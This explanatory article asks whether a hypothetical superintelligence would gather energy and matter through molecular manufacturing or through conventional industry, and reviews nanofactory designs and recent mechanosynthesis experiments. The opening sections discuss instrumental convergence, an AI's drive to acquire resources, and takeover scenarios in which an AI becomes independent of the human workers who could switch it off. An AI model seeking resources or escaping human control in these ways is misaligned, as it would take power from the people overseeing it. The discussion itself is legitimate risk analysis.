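# Whether a superintelligence would build on nanotechnology or on conventional energy and manufacturing

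## What are the two routes, and why would an AI with open-ended goals want either?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that predicts, plans and reasons about means and ends far better than any human. Writers who try to predict its behavior usually suppose that it would seek large amounts of energy, matter and computing power, but they disagree about how it would get them. Some expect molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which machines position reactive molecules to build objects with atomic precision. Others expect conventional industry, meaning mines, smelters, factories, power plants and robots that use known bulk processes, often powered by solar panels.

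Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, is the best-known advocate of the molecular view. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that a sufficiently capable system with even a limited connection to the outside world would soon stop needing human infrastructure. His usual example is a system that orders custom proteins and works up from them to microscopic replicators made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more guarded in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could work out this technology, but they allow that its first move might be something else, and the takeover story in the book doesn't involve molecular manufacturing.

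The doubters are a looser group. *For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer with some background in materials science, objects that a lack of intelligence is probably not the only thing that stops people from assembling arbitrary structures atom by atom. The writer also thinks the point is irrelevant to the danger, since a smarter-than-human AI could gain control by manipulating people and institutions. Other doubters expect robots that build robots to transform the world well before anyone, human or machine, completes molecular manufacturing. Even Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) is the classic technical case for the idea, writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI is pivotal and that physical technologies are secondary. (These sources are an essay, a book's website, a forum thread and a newsletter. None of them went through peer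 review, and the same is true of much of the quantitative work on the question.)

The word "nanotechnology" is ambiguous. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation that published notes on Drexler's views, points out that it now often refers to materials science and device fabrication that have little to do with his proposal. Sunscreen with zinc oxide nanoparticles counts as nanotechnology in that sense. "Molecular manufacturing" is the narrower term for what Drexler proposed, and "atomically precise manufacturing" means roughly the same thing.

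### Why more energy and matter would be useful

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that an agent with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) can pursue almost any goal better.

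His example is a chess robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. The goal doesn't include money or hardware, but more computing power would improve the robot's play and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. Omohundro (2013) adds in *Rational agents have universal drives* that resources an agent acquires early serve it for longer, and that whoever reaches them first can keep others away. Similarly, an efficiency improvement uses resources once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs. He mentions solar and fusion energy as examples of new ways to use existing resources, and notes that most resources are in space.

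In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include acquiring resources and improving technology. For an agent that builds things, better technology means making a wider range of structures, faster and more reliably, with less material and energy. He says molecular manufacturing, or some still more capable method, would serve an extremely wide range of goals.

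The argument is strongest for open-ended goals, which more resources always serve further. Examples are making as many paperclips as possible and calculating the digits of pi, since there is always another digit and another computer would find it sooner. Bostrom argues that goals which look closed can work the same way. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and maximises the probability that it has made them. After making the last one, it could spend further resources on checking the count, then on checking the check, with each round adding a little less confidence than the one before. It would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and acquiring resources had no relevant drawback. If each extra test had even a small drawback, the agent would eventually stop.

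Open-ended goals give an AI a reason to want both routes, but they don't determine which it would choose. Conventional industry could bring in energy and matter by methods that already work, while molecular manufacturing might get more out of each joule and each atom. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" seems to fit this choice, although he does not apply it here. It holds that a rational system shifts resources between its parts until an extra unit would contribute equally in each. A superintelligence following this principle would probably build factories and do research at the same time, in proportions that depend on how soon the research would produce results. Bostrom likewise lists reasons a superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped, including that development would take too many resources for the expected benefit, or that the superintelligence strongly prefers early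 benefits. The choice therefore depends on the resources each route requires, how fast it produces results and when it can start doing so. Knowing the AI's final goal does not help much in estimating these.

The argument describes what would be useful to an agent that has lasting goals and can plan for them. Its main limit is that it does not show that real AI systems will be such agents. Omohundro's definition includes the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for designers to counteract these tendencies. Bostrom's companion claim, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, concerns which agents are possible, not which ones developers will produce. He adds that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it takes too many resources, and that a latecomer among equally powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. He also notes that an agent's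 particular actions are hard to predict even where the reasons for them are clear.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow challenges the convergence thesis more directly by applying decision theory to an imagined agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that rationality biases such an agent towards, for instance, choices that leave less to chance and preserve its present desires, but he does not find better than even odds that its choices will promote resource acquisition. One possible reply is that a model of a single choice leaves out how resources gained now can help an agent with later decisions. In any case, an agent that wants as many paperclips as it can get, unlike one with random desires, has a use for matter almost by definition. Gallow's result therefore bears much more on how common agents that seek resources would be than on what one of them would do.

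### Energy source and production method

The debate often merges two nearly independent choices. A builder needs a source of energy, such as sunlight, chemical fuel or nuclear reactions, and a method of production, which may be molecular or bulk. Nanotechnology and solar power can therefore be combined, as in Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* of replicators that run on solar power and build themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air.

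Nanotechnology could also run on ordinary energy sources. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a molecular product that would use glucose from the bloodstream as fuel. A nanofactory (a proposed machine that does molecular manufacturing on a large scale and could build another like itself) could draw its electricity from any power plant.

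| Energy source | Bulk production | Molecular production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight | Solar panels that power smelters and robot factories | Yudkowsky's airborne replicators |
| Chemical fuel | Steelmaking with coal | Freitas's artificial red blood cell |
| Nuclear reactions | Factories on reactor power | A nanofactory on reactor power |

The two routes can also be combined. In the discussion under *For FAI*, one commenter describes self-copying molecular machinery that needs electricity and purified feedstock, at a site that would look more like a modern mine than a swarm. Another suggests using current from photovoltaic panels to turn carbon dioxide into organic molecules in a tank, then processing those into useful materials. Nanotechnology could also supply the large-scale infrastructure. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes tiny replicators grouping together into large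 structures such as power plants.

When the two choices are considered separately, the camps disagree less about energy than their slogans suggest, since both can start with sunlight. They differ over what kind of machine would collect it, how quickly that machine could make another, and how long it would take to produce the first one.

### Terms and standards of comparison

A replicator is any system that can produce a copy of itself from raw inputs. An alga is one, and so is an industrial economy, even though no factory or robot in it could copy itself alone. A population of replicators with a constant growth rate λ grows by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, so its doubling time is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* claims a doubling time of one hour for replicators of the type Drexler analysed.

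Embodied energy is the energy used to make a kilogram of material or a finished device. Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

Payback time also limits growth. If a large field of these panels puts all of its output into making more, and each new panel starts work as soon as it is finished, the field grows at a rate of a tenth of its size per day and doubles in about 6.9 days (0.69 divided by 0.1). This is the best case, with no delays and no shortage of anything except energy. A microscopic solar-powered replicator has the same constraint, because it has to collect the energy for a copy before it can finish one.

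Copying speed is thus the first standard for comparing the routes, and energy per product is closely tied to it. Energy per kilogram can be misleading because a light diamond strut might do the same job as a heavy steel one, so it is fairer to compare the energy needed to make each strut.

Total resources also matter, because exponential growth lasts only until something runs out. On Earth, both routes would face the same supply of sunlight. An agent that can leave the planet has far more resources available. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares mention pulling hydrogen out of stars and fusing it in reactors.

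Development time matters because nanofactories do not exist yet, whereas conventional industry does. How much it matters depends on the replicators' doubling time. If they doubled every hour and nothing ran short, one gram would pass a billion tonnes after fifty doublings, or about two days. At that speed the starting stock would hardly matter, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on when the first replicator worked. With a doubling time of one year, the same growth would take half a century, and a large existing industrial base would be a serious advantage. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* treats the development work as mostly a matter of thinking, with a fairly short phase of experiments. The materials scientist in *For FAI* finds that assumption hard to believe.

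The last standard is dependence on people. A superintelligence would presumably begin as software in data centres that people power, cool and repair, and it would need those people until it could replace them. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's usual example of how a system could become independent of human infrastructure is molecular manufacturing, which he says he chose because fairly detailed analysis already exists of the least it should be able to do. On the conventional route, the superintelligence would have to use robots to run the mines, chip plants and power grid and to do the repairs, and until then the workers could still walk out or switch things off.

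## How is molecular manufacturing supposed to work?

Drexler did most of the detailed analysis that Yudkowsky relies on, although the idea is older. In a 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that nothing in physics forbids building things atom by atom. As a path towards this, Drexler proposed in a 1981 journal article that chemists learn to design proteins and use them to build machinery that positions reactive molecules precisely. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) imagined "replicating assemblers", microscopic machines that would build products and copies of themselves. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), covered the physics and engineering, and he published *Nanosystems* a year later.

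By then, as Drexler (2006) recalls in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, further study had convinced him that tiny self-replicating machines were needlessly complex and inefficient, and that desktop-scale factories would be far simpler. Yudkowsky's airborne replicators look more like the older idea. That makes it hard to apply Drexler's numbers to them, because a factory can rely on prepared feedstock and a cooling system, and a replicator drifting in the air would have neither.

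Nobody has built a nanofactory or an assembler, so every performance figure for a nanofactory is calculated from a design rather than measured. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, warn that the technology may not be feasible, and the chemist Richard Smalley insisted that it was not.

### From feedstock to finished product

A nanofactory would start with simple chemicals. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page by a loose group of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, suggests natural gas, propane or acetylene, plus traces of molecules containing oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. One wrong molecule can ruin a part or jam a mechanism, so in *Nanosystems* Drexler proposes sorting the molecules with receptors, which are pockets that bind one kind of molecule much more strongly than others and can then release it. Several receptors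 in a row remove more contaminants at each step. The molecules come out in an orderly stream, so the next machine can pick them up without searching.

That machine attaches each molecule to a tool tip, which holds one end and leaves a reactive end exposed. In a popular account quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Drexler compares a loaded tool to a stapler with a single staple. The surroundings have to be inert because a reactive tip would bond to the first stray water or oxygen molecule it touched. Designers usually assume a vacuum or a noble gas.

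Mechanosynthesis means making chemical bonds by mechanically placing reactive molecules where they should react. In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules collide at random, so chemists control the result by choosing molecules that react mainly at the desired spot, whereas in mechanosynthesis the tool's position determines where the reaction happens. The tool comes down on the workpiece, adds or removes one or a few atoms, withdraws and picks up a new load. A finished diamond surface normally carries a layer of hydrogen that keeps it from reacting, so one tool has to pull off a hydrogen atom before another can add carbon there.

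A factory that copies itself also has to make its own tools. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished three years of quantum-chemistry calculations on 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips, which together should be enough to build diamond, graphene and the tips themselves, and to recharge the tips. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes laboratory work that has got as far as placing carbon fragments at chosen sites. The intended material is "diamondoid", which in this debate covers diamond and other stiff, strongly bonded solids such as carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and sapphire.

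Designers disagree about what should hold the tools. A molecular mill carries tools and workpieces on moving belts that press them together, and each station repeats a single reaction. This is fast and wastes little energy, but a new part may need new stations. A programmable arm can carry out many different reactions but needs instructions for every move. Drexler's factory design uses mills to make standard blocks up to about a micrometre across, then arms to join them.

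In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) avoids mills because nobody had worked out how many different stations a factory would need. He fills his factory with identical programmable fabricators, each about 200 nanometres across, and assumes someone has already invented them. Each fabricator builds one block of its own size. Slightly larger machines press eight of these blocks together into a cube twice as wide, and still larger machines do the same with the resulting cubes. After nineteen doublings, a 200-nanometre block has become a 10.5-centimetre one. The faces of the blocks have interlocking ridges that spread and lock on contact, so joining them needs no chemistry. Phoenix estimates that moving the blocks through all the assembly stages would take a few seconds in total; nearly all the production time goes into placing atoms.

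All this activity releases heat. Phoenix allows 10,000 zeptojoules (10^-17 joules) per atom, of which forming the bonds takes about 1,000, friction perhaps 4,000 and computation another 1,000, with the rest as a margin. The full allowance comes to 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A factory of half a cubic metre making 4 kilograms in three hours would give off about 200 kilowatts, as much as a hundred electric kettles. His design removes the heat with a liquid full of tiny encapsulated ice particles, which absorb energy as they melt. A flow of just under two litres per second would hold the whole factory at 0 °C.

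Much of this heat may be avoidable. Freitas and Merkle calculate that if all the energy of a carbon atom's bonds turns into heat, the loss is 1,112 zeptojoules per atom, or about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Very stiff machinery might lose even less by letting the forming bond pull the tool in and recovering the work, as from a spring. Phoenix warns that the large forces involved may instead make early tools snap into place, losing the energy.

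The last step is to build a second nanofactory. The first one must be able to make every kind of part it contains and get the copy out through its own outlet. Phoenix's factory is mostly empty space and coolant channels, so it takes up about a hundred times the volume of its parts packed tightly. He suggests making the copy as a folded package of about 3.5 litres, which would open up afterwards. He estimates that the instructions would take up 10 to 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte in the worst case.

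### Why small machines should be productive

The hand of a one-metre robot arm, moving at one metre per second, takes about a second to travel the arm's length. The hand of a 100-nanometre arm, moving at the same speed, takes a ten-millionth of a second. The small arm can move that fast because the stress from starting and stopping does not increase as the machine shrinks. The acceleration rises, but the mass falls faster. Operating frequency is therefore inversely proportional to size. If the parts the machine handles shrink in proportion, each move still handles the same fraction of the machine's mass, so a machine ten million times smaller handles its own mass in a ten-millionth of the time.

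Small size is a much greater advantage, however, for machines that place single atoms, because atoms don't shrink with the machine. An arm ten times longer contains about a thousand times as many atoms and makes a tenth as many moves per second, so it takes ten thousand times as long to place its own weight in atoms. The designs therefore use the smallest machines to place atoms and bigger ones only to join blocks. Across the ten stages of Drexler's factory, the machines and the components they handle get larger, and the operating frequencies get lower.

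One small machine would be too slow to be useful. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5×10^25 atoms, so a single tip placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. Each tip can place 3.6 billion atoms in an hour, so a factory would need about 1.4×10^16 tips to make a kilogram in that time.

All this machinery would weigh very little. Freitas and Merkle report that the smallest complete assembler in *Nanosystems* has about 2×10^7 atoms. If every tip came with a device of that size, all 1.4×10^16 devices would weigh under 6 grams, and each would place its own weight in atoms every 20 seconds. Drexler meant this assembler as a simple early machine, not a fast one, so the comparison is only about size. It still suggests that most of the mass of a one-kilogram factory could go to sorting, assembly, power, cooling and spares.

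A million placements per second is an assumption, though a fairly modest one by the standards of this argument. A 100-nanometre arm that travels its own length and back for each placement would have to move at about 0.2 metres per second. Drexler also notes, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second even though it has to wait for them to drift in. Phoenix's fabricators are much slower and heavier. Each takes three hours to place 1.4 billion atoms, or about 130,000 per second, and he needs 1.4×10^17 fabricators working at once to produce 4 kilograms.

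At the other extreme, Hall (1999), in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, describes a molecular mill with belts running at 10 metres per second. In a millisecond, it would make as many parts as it contains. Hall presents this as an extreme case. Mills could not run this fast in bulk, because cooling would limit a nanofactory long before the speed of its parts did. If placing each atom released the 1,112 zeptojoules that Freitas and Merkle calculate, one kilogram of these mills would give off about 56 gigawatts of heat, the output of more than fifty large power stations. At a production rate of one kilogram per hour, the same heat per atom would come to 15 kilowatts.

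### Thermal motion and errors

Everything above absolute zero vibrates, and a tool tip that vibrates too much will put its atom in the wrong place. For a tip held by a spring-like support, the typical displacement in one direction is

σ = √(kT/k_s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the stiffness, meaning the force needed to push the tip aside per unit of distance. At 300 K (about room temperature) and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the tip typically wanders by about a seventh of a bond length.

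Large excursions cause errors, and their likelihood depends very strongly on stiffness. Pushing this tip aside by a full bond length takes 27 times the thermal energy kT, so the tip is about e^-27 times as likely to be there as on target, or less than two in a trillion. With half the stiffness the figure is about one in a million, and with double the stiffness it is about three in a trillion trillion. The likelihood also depends strongly on the size of the miss. The same tip is off by half a bond length about a thousandth as often as it is on target, so the reactions have to tolerate misses of that size. These figures are only a rough guide, because real error rates also depend on how the forces between the atoms change as the tip approaches. Drexler models those effects separately in *Nanosystems*.

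Small size is a disadvantage here. If an arm keeps its shape but becomes ten times smaller, it also becomes ten times less stiff, and its tip wanders about three times as far. This is why Drexler's arms are short and thick, and why diamond is preferred to floppier materials such as protein. Cooling an arm from room temperature to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, only halves the displacement.

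Drexler's published error rates vary with the machine. In a 1991 account quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he says designers can hold errors to one in a trillion (10^-12). Freitas and Merkle report that *Nanosystems* gives an expected rate of 10^-15 per operation for mature systems, and say that the minimal assembler could tolerate 10^-8. If each operation places one atom, a rate of 10^-8 would produce an average of 0.2 errors per copy of a device with 2×10^7 atoms, so about four copies in five would be flawless. The same rate would leave about 14 errors in one of Phoenix's 1.4-billion-atom blocks.

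How much errors matter depends on where they fall. Merkle's 1999 assembler design, on which Phoenix loosely bases his fabricator, has a wall made of a single graphite sheet of 25 million atoms, and one hole would let in contaminants that ruin the work inside. The assembler makes two copies and destroys itself to release them, so the population can't grow unless more than half of the copies work. Phoenix concludes that the assembler's error rate must be lower than one in 25 million and probably close to one in a billion.

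Natural radiation would damage a molecular factory even if its chemistry were perfect. Drexler estimates that a cubic micrometre of small moving parts has up to a 3% chance of damage per year. Phoenix's factory has so many devices that about ten billion of them would fail or produce a bad block in each three-hour cycle. To compensate, Phoenix includes nine units for every eight the factory needs at each of the four smallest levels of assembly, which adds about 60% to the mass of the fabricators. This redundancy is one of the better-developed parts of his design, and it doesn't depend on the details of the chemistry.

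### Claimed output and copying time

| Design | Factory mass | Output | Time to copy itself | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Nanosystems* | About 1 kg | About 1 kg in 1 hour | About 1 hour | The factory can make all of its own parts |
| Phoenix | 10 kg or less | 4 kg in 3 hours | As little as 15 hours | Someone has built a reliable fabricator |
| Drexler in 2006 | 10 kg | 10 kg in hours or less | Not stated | Technical studies of nanofactories are right |

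The one-hour doubling time in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* matches the top row. Freitas and Merkle say the factory copies itself in an hour if it can manufacture all of its own components. Phoenix's objection to mills concerns this condition, since nobody had counted the stations that a self-copying set of mills would require. His own figures are inexact. The summary of his design gives fifteen hours for a copy, while the detailed section gives three or four production cycles of three hours each, a total of nine to twelve hours. He calls the three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible".

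In Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler explains that his method deliberately relies on textbook science and leaves out poorly understood physics. That is a good reason to take the calculations for single components seriously, but a weaker reason to trust the figures for a whole factory, where a single missing part or an unexpected reaction could stop production. A US National Research Council committee, in a 2006 review quoted by the Nanofactory Collaboration, found the error rates, speeds and efficiencies of such systems hard to predict reliably. The committee had learned of no experiments that would settle the matter and recommended doing some.

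The copying times also leave out the power supply. Phoenix puts the total energy use, including cooling, at less than 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and he equates a one-gigawatt power station with four square miles of solar collectors, or about 100 watts per square metre. Drexler suggests that a nanofactory could make flexible solar sheet for about a cent per square metre at a dollar per kilogram, which implies 10 grams per square metre. At Phoenix's upper figure, a square metre of this sheet would take 2.5 kilowatt-hours to make and about 26 hours to generate that much energy. A solar-powered system would then need at least 18 hours to double (0.69 times 26), even if the factory could copy itself in a minute.

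With losses of only 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the same limit falls to about an hour. A doubling time of one hour on sunlight is therefore not obviously impossible, but it would require very light collectors and machinery that wastes little energy beyond that of the bonds. Both estimates ignore the energy needed to make the feedstock, a serious omission for a replicator that had to get its carbon from the air.

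Phoenix also calculates that going from one fabricator to a full factory would take 250 to 300 production cycles, or about 40 days. The first fabricator would build a pair, the pair would build four, and so on through about sixty designs, each with roughly twice the capacity of the one before. He argues that engineers could design and simulate most of the factory in advance, but his estimate includes no time for redesign and assumes that every version works at the first attempt. It also assumes that a working fabricator already exists, and Phoenix does not estimate how hard it would be to build one.

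## How much of molecular manufacturing exists, and how soon could a superintelligence complete it?

As of October 2026, laboratories can perform mechanosynthetic reactions one at a time on silicon surfaces at very low temperatures. The largest carbon pattern in recent published work has 18 atoms, about a millionth as many as Drexler's smallest assembler. Nobody has yet made a working machine part this way.

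### Moving single atoms

The experiments use scanning probe microscopes. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a conducting tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. An atomic force microscope measures the force between tip and surface. Either kind of tip can also move atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across nickel at 4 K to spell the company's name. In 2016 Sander Otte's group at Delft stored about a kilobyte of data in the positions of missing chlorine atoms on copper at 77 K. Rewriting a 64-bit block took about ten minutes, or roughly ten seconds per bit. Nanofactory designs rely on each tip making at least a hundred thousand placements per second.

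These patterns are flat and rely on atoms that slide fairly easily. Machine parts would need strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, and those are harder to make and break on demand. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used force alone to pull single atoms out of a silicon surface at 78 K and to put atoms back. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues exchanged atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature. They wrote "Si" in silicon atoms on a tin-covered surface in about an hour and a half.

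Silicon coated with hydrogen has been the most useful material so far. Electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope can knock off a chosen hydrogen atom, leaving a reactive site, called a dangling bond, where a gas molecule can attach. Physicists have built single-atom transistors and quantum devices by placing phosphorus atoms this way. But the gas molecules land in random orientations. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) notes that atomically precise placement has worked for only a few elements and starting molecules.

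AI programs can already run some of these instruments. Researchers at Jülich and their partners reported in 2020 that a reinforcement-learning program had learned to peel single organic molecules off a silver surface, and a team at Aalto University trained another in 2022 to slide silver atoms into position. These programs save a lot of tedious work, but they don't add new bond-forming reactions, where most of the difficulty lies.

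### Building with carbon and silicon

Barrera and the paper's other authors work for CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose sister company makes passports and banknotes. In 2019 the Government of Canada promised 40 million Canadian dollars towards the firm's 220-million-dollar project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, with fraud-proof security features as an early use (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*). Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle co-wrote all three of the company's recent papers.

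In an ordinary tunnelling microscope, nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, so its chemistry is hard to predict. The company's "inverted mode" avoids this problem by using tall molecules scattered across the sample as the tips. The probe above them ends in a flat patch of crystalline silicon tens of nanometres across. Each molecule has three legs that attach to the sample, a rigid cage for a body, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The operator removes the iodine with a voltage, sets the voltage to zero, and brings the probe and molecule together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until they react. A nearby molecule then serves as a fresh tip for inspecting the result.

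Barrera and colleagues used this method to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon. Their calculations show why it works at 4.4 K, where there is almost no heat to drive a reaction. When the molecule is far away, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (eV) keeps the hydrogen in place, but the barrier shrinks as the molecule approaches and finally disappears.

In May 2026 the company reported that it could also add atoms (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms to prepare a site, then pressed a carbon pair onto it. They used nine pairs to make an X of 18 carbon atoms. By pressing a second pair onto one already in place, they also made a four-carbon chain, which nobody had reported on silicon before. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*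 (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) described adding carbon to bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it.

| Operation | Surface | Temperature | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Add a carbon pair at a prepared site | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Add a second pair beside the first | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
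| Lengthen one of the pairs to a four-carbon chain | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Lengthen the other pair as well | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
| Add a carbon pair without preparing the site | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom with a modified tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with a modified tool | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

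These are good results for a young technique, but a factory would need far better ones. If the four steps that build two neighbouring chains are independent, all four succeed about 70% of the time, and the result contains only eight carbon atoms. The true failure rate for silicon removal is probably below 2%, since 163 removals produced no failures. Freitas and Merkle's least demanding assembler requires an error rate of one in a hundred million operations. Confirming that rate directly would take about 300 million trials without a failure, or some 570 years on one microscope at a trial a minute. Researchers would need many tips working in parallel, or a theory they could trust without the test.

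Correcting errors would relax the requirement. In one case Blue and colleagues left a stray silicon atom on the surface and removed it with another molecule. That works when someone inspects the site after every step, but a factory couldn't run that slowly.

Several other pieces of a nanofactory are missing. Chemists synthesise the tool molecules by ordinary methods, and each molecule carries out one reaction before the operator moves to a new one, whereas a factory would have to recharge its tools. The workpiece is silicon, not diamond. The evidence is also limited. All three papers are preprints by the company's own researchers, who identify each structure partly by comparing blurry images with simulated ones. Blue and colleagues declare financial interests in the work and keep the underlying data private as company property.

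### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle had been working towards this since 2000, when both were at the company Zyvex and began the effort that became the Nanofactory Collaboration. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries. The plan was to achieve mechanosynthesis with diamond, then assemble the resulting parts under computer control, then run huge numbers of assembly lines in parallel. Software for designing and simulating molecular machines would support this work. A timeline that assumed ideal funding had the three steps finished by 2023 and nanofactories on sale by 2030.

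The work had little funding. The group estimates that participants contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or less than $4 million over the decade. In *Nanofactory Roadmap*, Freitas and Merkle list a comprehensive research proposal that dates from 2008 but was not published until 2025.

Nearly everything the participants published was theory or simulation. In a 2004 paper on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list, David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool was made of diamond-like cages with two germanium atoms at the corners, meant to hold the carbon loosely enough to release it. The carbon bonded to the diamond without trouble, but when the tool pulled away, it took the carbon back in four runs out of five. A version with silicon in place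 of germanium failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse. In a later paper, the group used a more detailed simulation and claimed that the germanium tool would work reliably.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He was an unlikely recruit because he had written a detailed critique of Drexler's proposals during a 2004 debate with a supporter. His experiments had about $3 million in funding for five years from October 2008, but he dropped diamond after ten months. Only one group had imaged the relevant diamond surface atom by atom, and experimenters can't tell whether a reaction has worked without an image. The team switched to silicon and showed that a tip could flip surface atoms between two positions by mechanical force, which was solid physics but didn't involve building a structure.

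A computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials reviewed this history in 2023, after consulting Moriarty. The physicist found the Collaboration's calculations competent but thought diamond mechanosynthesis was more or less dead as a research field, and guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the current rate of work, if it was possible at all. The physicist also suggested that simulating silicon as well as diamond might have given the experimenters results they could use.

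The results from Ottawa support the suggestion about silicon and make the 60-year guess seem somewhat less reliable. The new tool molecule resembles the one from 2004, with a carbon pair attached to germanium in a diamond-like cage. Progress came after a company spent tens of times more money and chose a surface it could image, so at least part of the earlier stagnation was due to lack of effort. Still, the company was founded in 2017, its first paper on a mechanical reaction appeared only in December 2025, and the work has not yet extended to diamond.

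Researchers have not agreed on a plan for the remaining work either. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) collects several competing proposals from a workshop, including a printer that would position ready-made molecular blocks instead of single atoms. In a brief investigation, Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

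### Objections to the chemistry and the machines

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a cage-shaped form of carbon, made the best-known case that molecular assemblers can't work. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to all fit where the reaction happens. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger strongly enough to be carried might not come off.

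Drexler replied that his proposal has no such fingers. The tool holds a reactive molecule by one end, and the structures on either side hold the remaining atoms in place, much as an enzyme does. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that enzymes need water and that water-based chemistry can't make most of the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that enzymes only showed that positional control was possible and that his machines would work without water. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together gave too little control over what they would do. Open Philanthropy's notes of a 2015 conversation record Drexler's complaint that Smalley had attacked a device able to build any possible object, which was never part of the proposal.

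The recent experiments help with this dispute because they tested something very close to sticky fingers. After the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, retracting the molecule strains several bonds until one breaks. On a prepared site, the bond between carbon and germanium nearly always broke, so the tool released its load. On bare silicon, that bond broke only 54% of the time, and in many of the other attempts the tool tore a silicon atom out of the surface. Blue and colleagues then made a version of the tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium. It never released its carbon in 163 attempts. Stickiness is therefore a real problem, but at least in this case chemists could control it by choosing the right atoms and preparing the site.

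The "fat fingers" objection is harder to judge. One molecule on one side and a crystal on the other were enough to control these reactions, which supports Drexler. But the reaction sites were mostly open, and a crowded corner inside a machine part would be a much harder test. The lowest success rate on prepared silicon, 84%, came when the tool had to work right beside a finished four-carbon chain. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the carbon sometimes bonded to that chain, though with only 32 attempts, the lower rate could be partly due to chance.

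Richard Jones, a physicist and the author of *Soft Machines* (2004), doubts the machinery of molecular manufacturing more than the chemistry. At the nanometre scale and room temperature, thermal motion constantly shakes everything, surfaces cling to each other, and water behaves like thick syrup. Cells take advantage of these conditions. Their proteins fold by themselves, find each other by random motion and work by changing shape. Jones argues that floppy, self-assembling machinery suits these conditions much better than miniature gears and bearings. He says designers of rigid machines have to overcome conditions that biology uses, but he doesn't say that such machines break any physical law.

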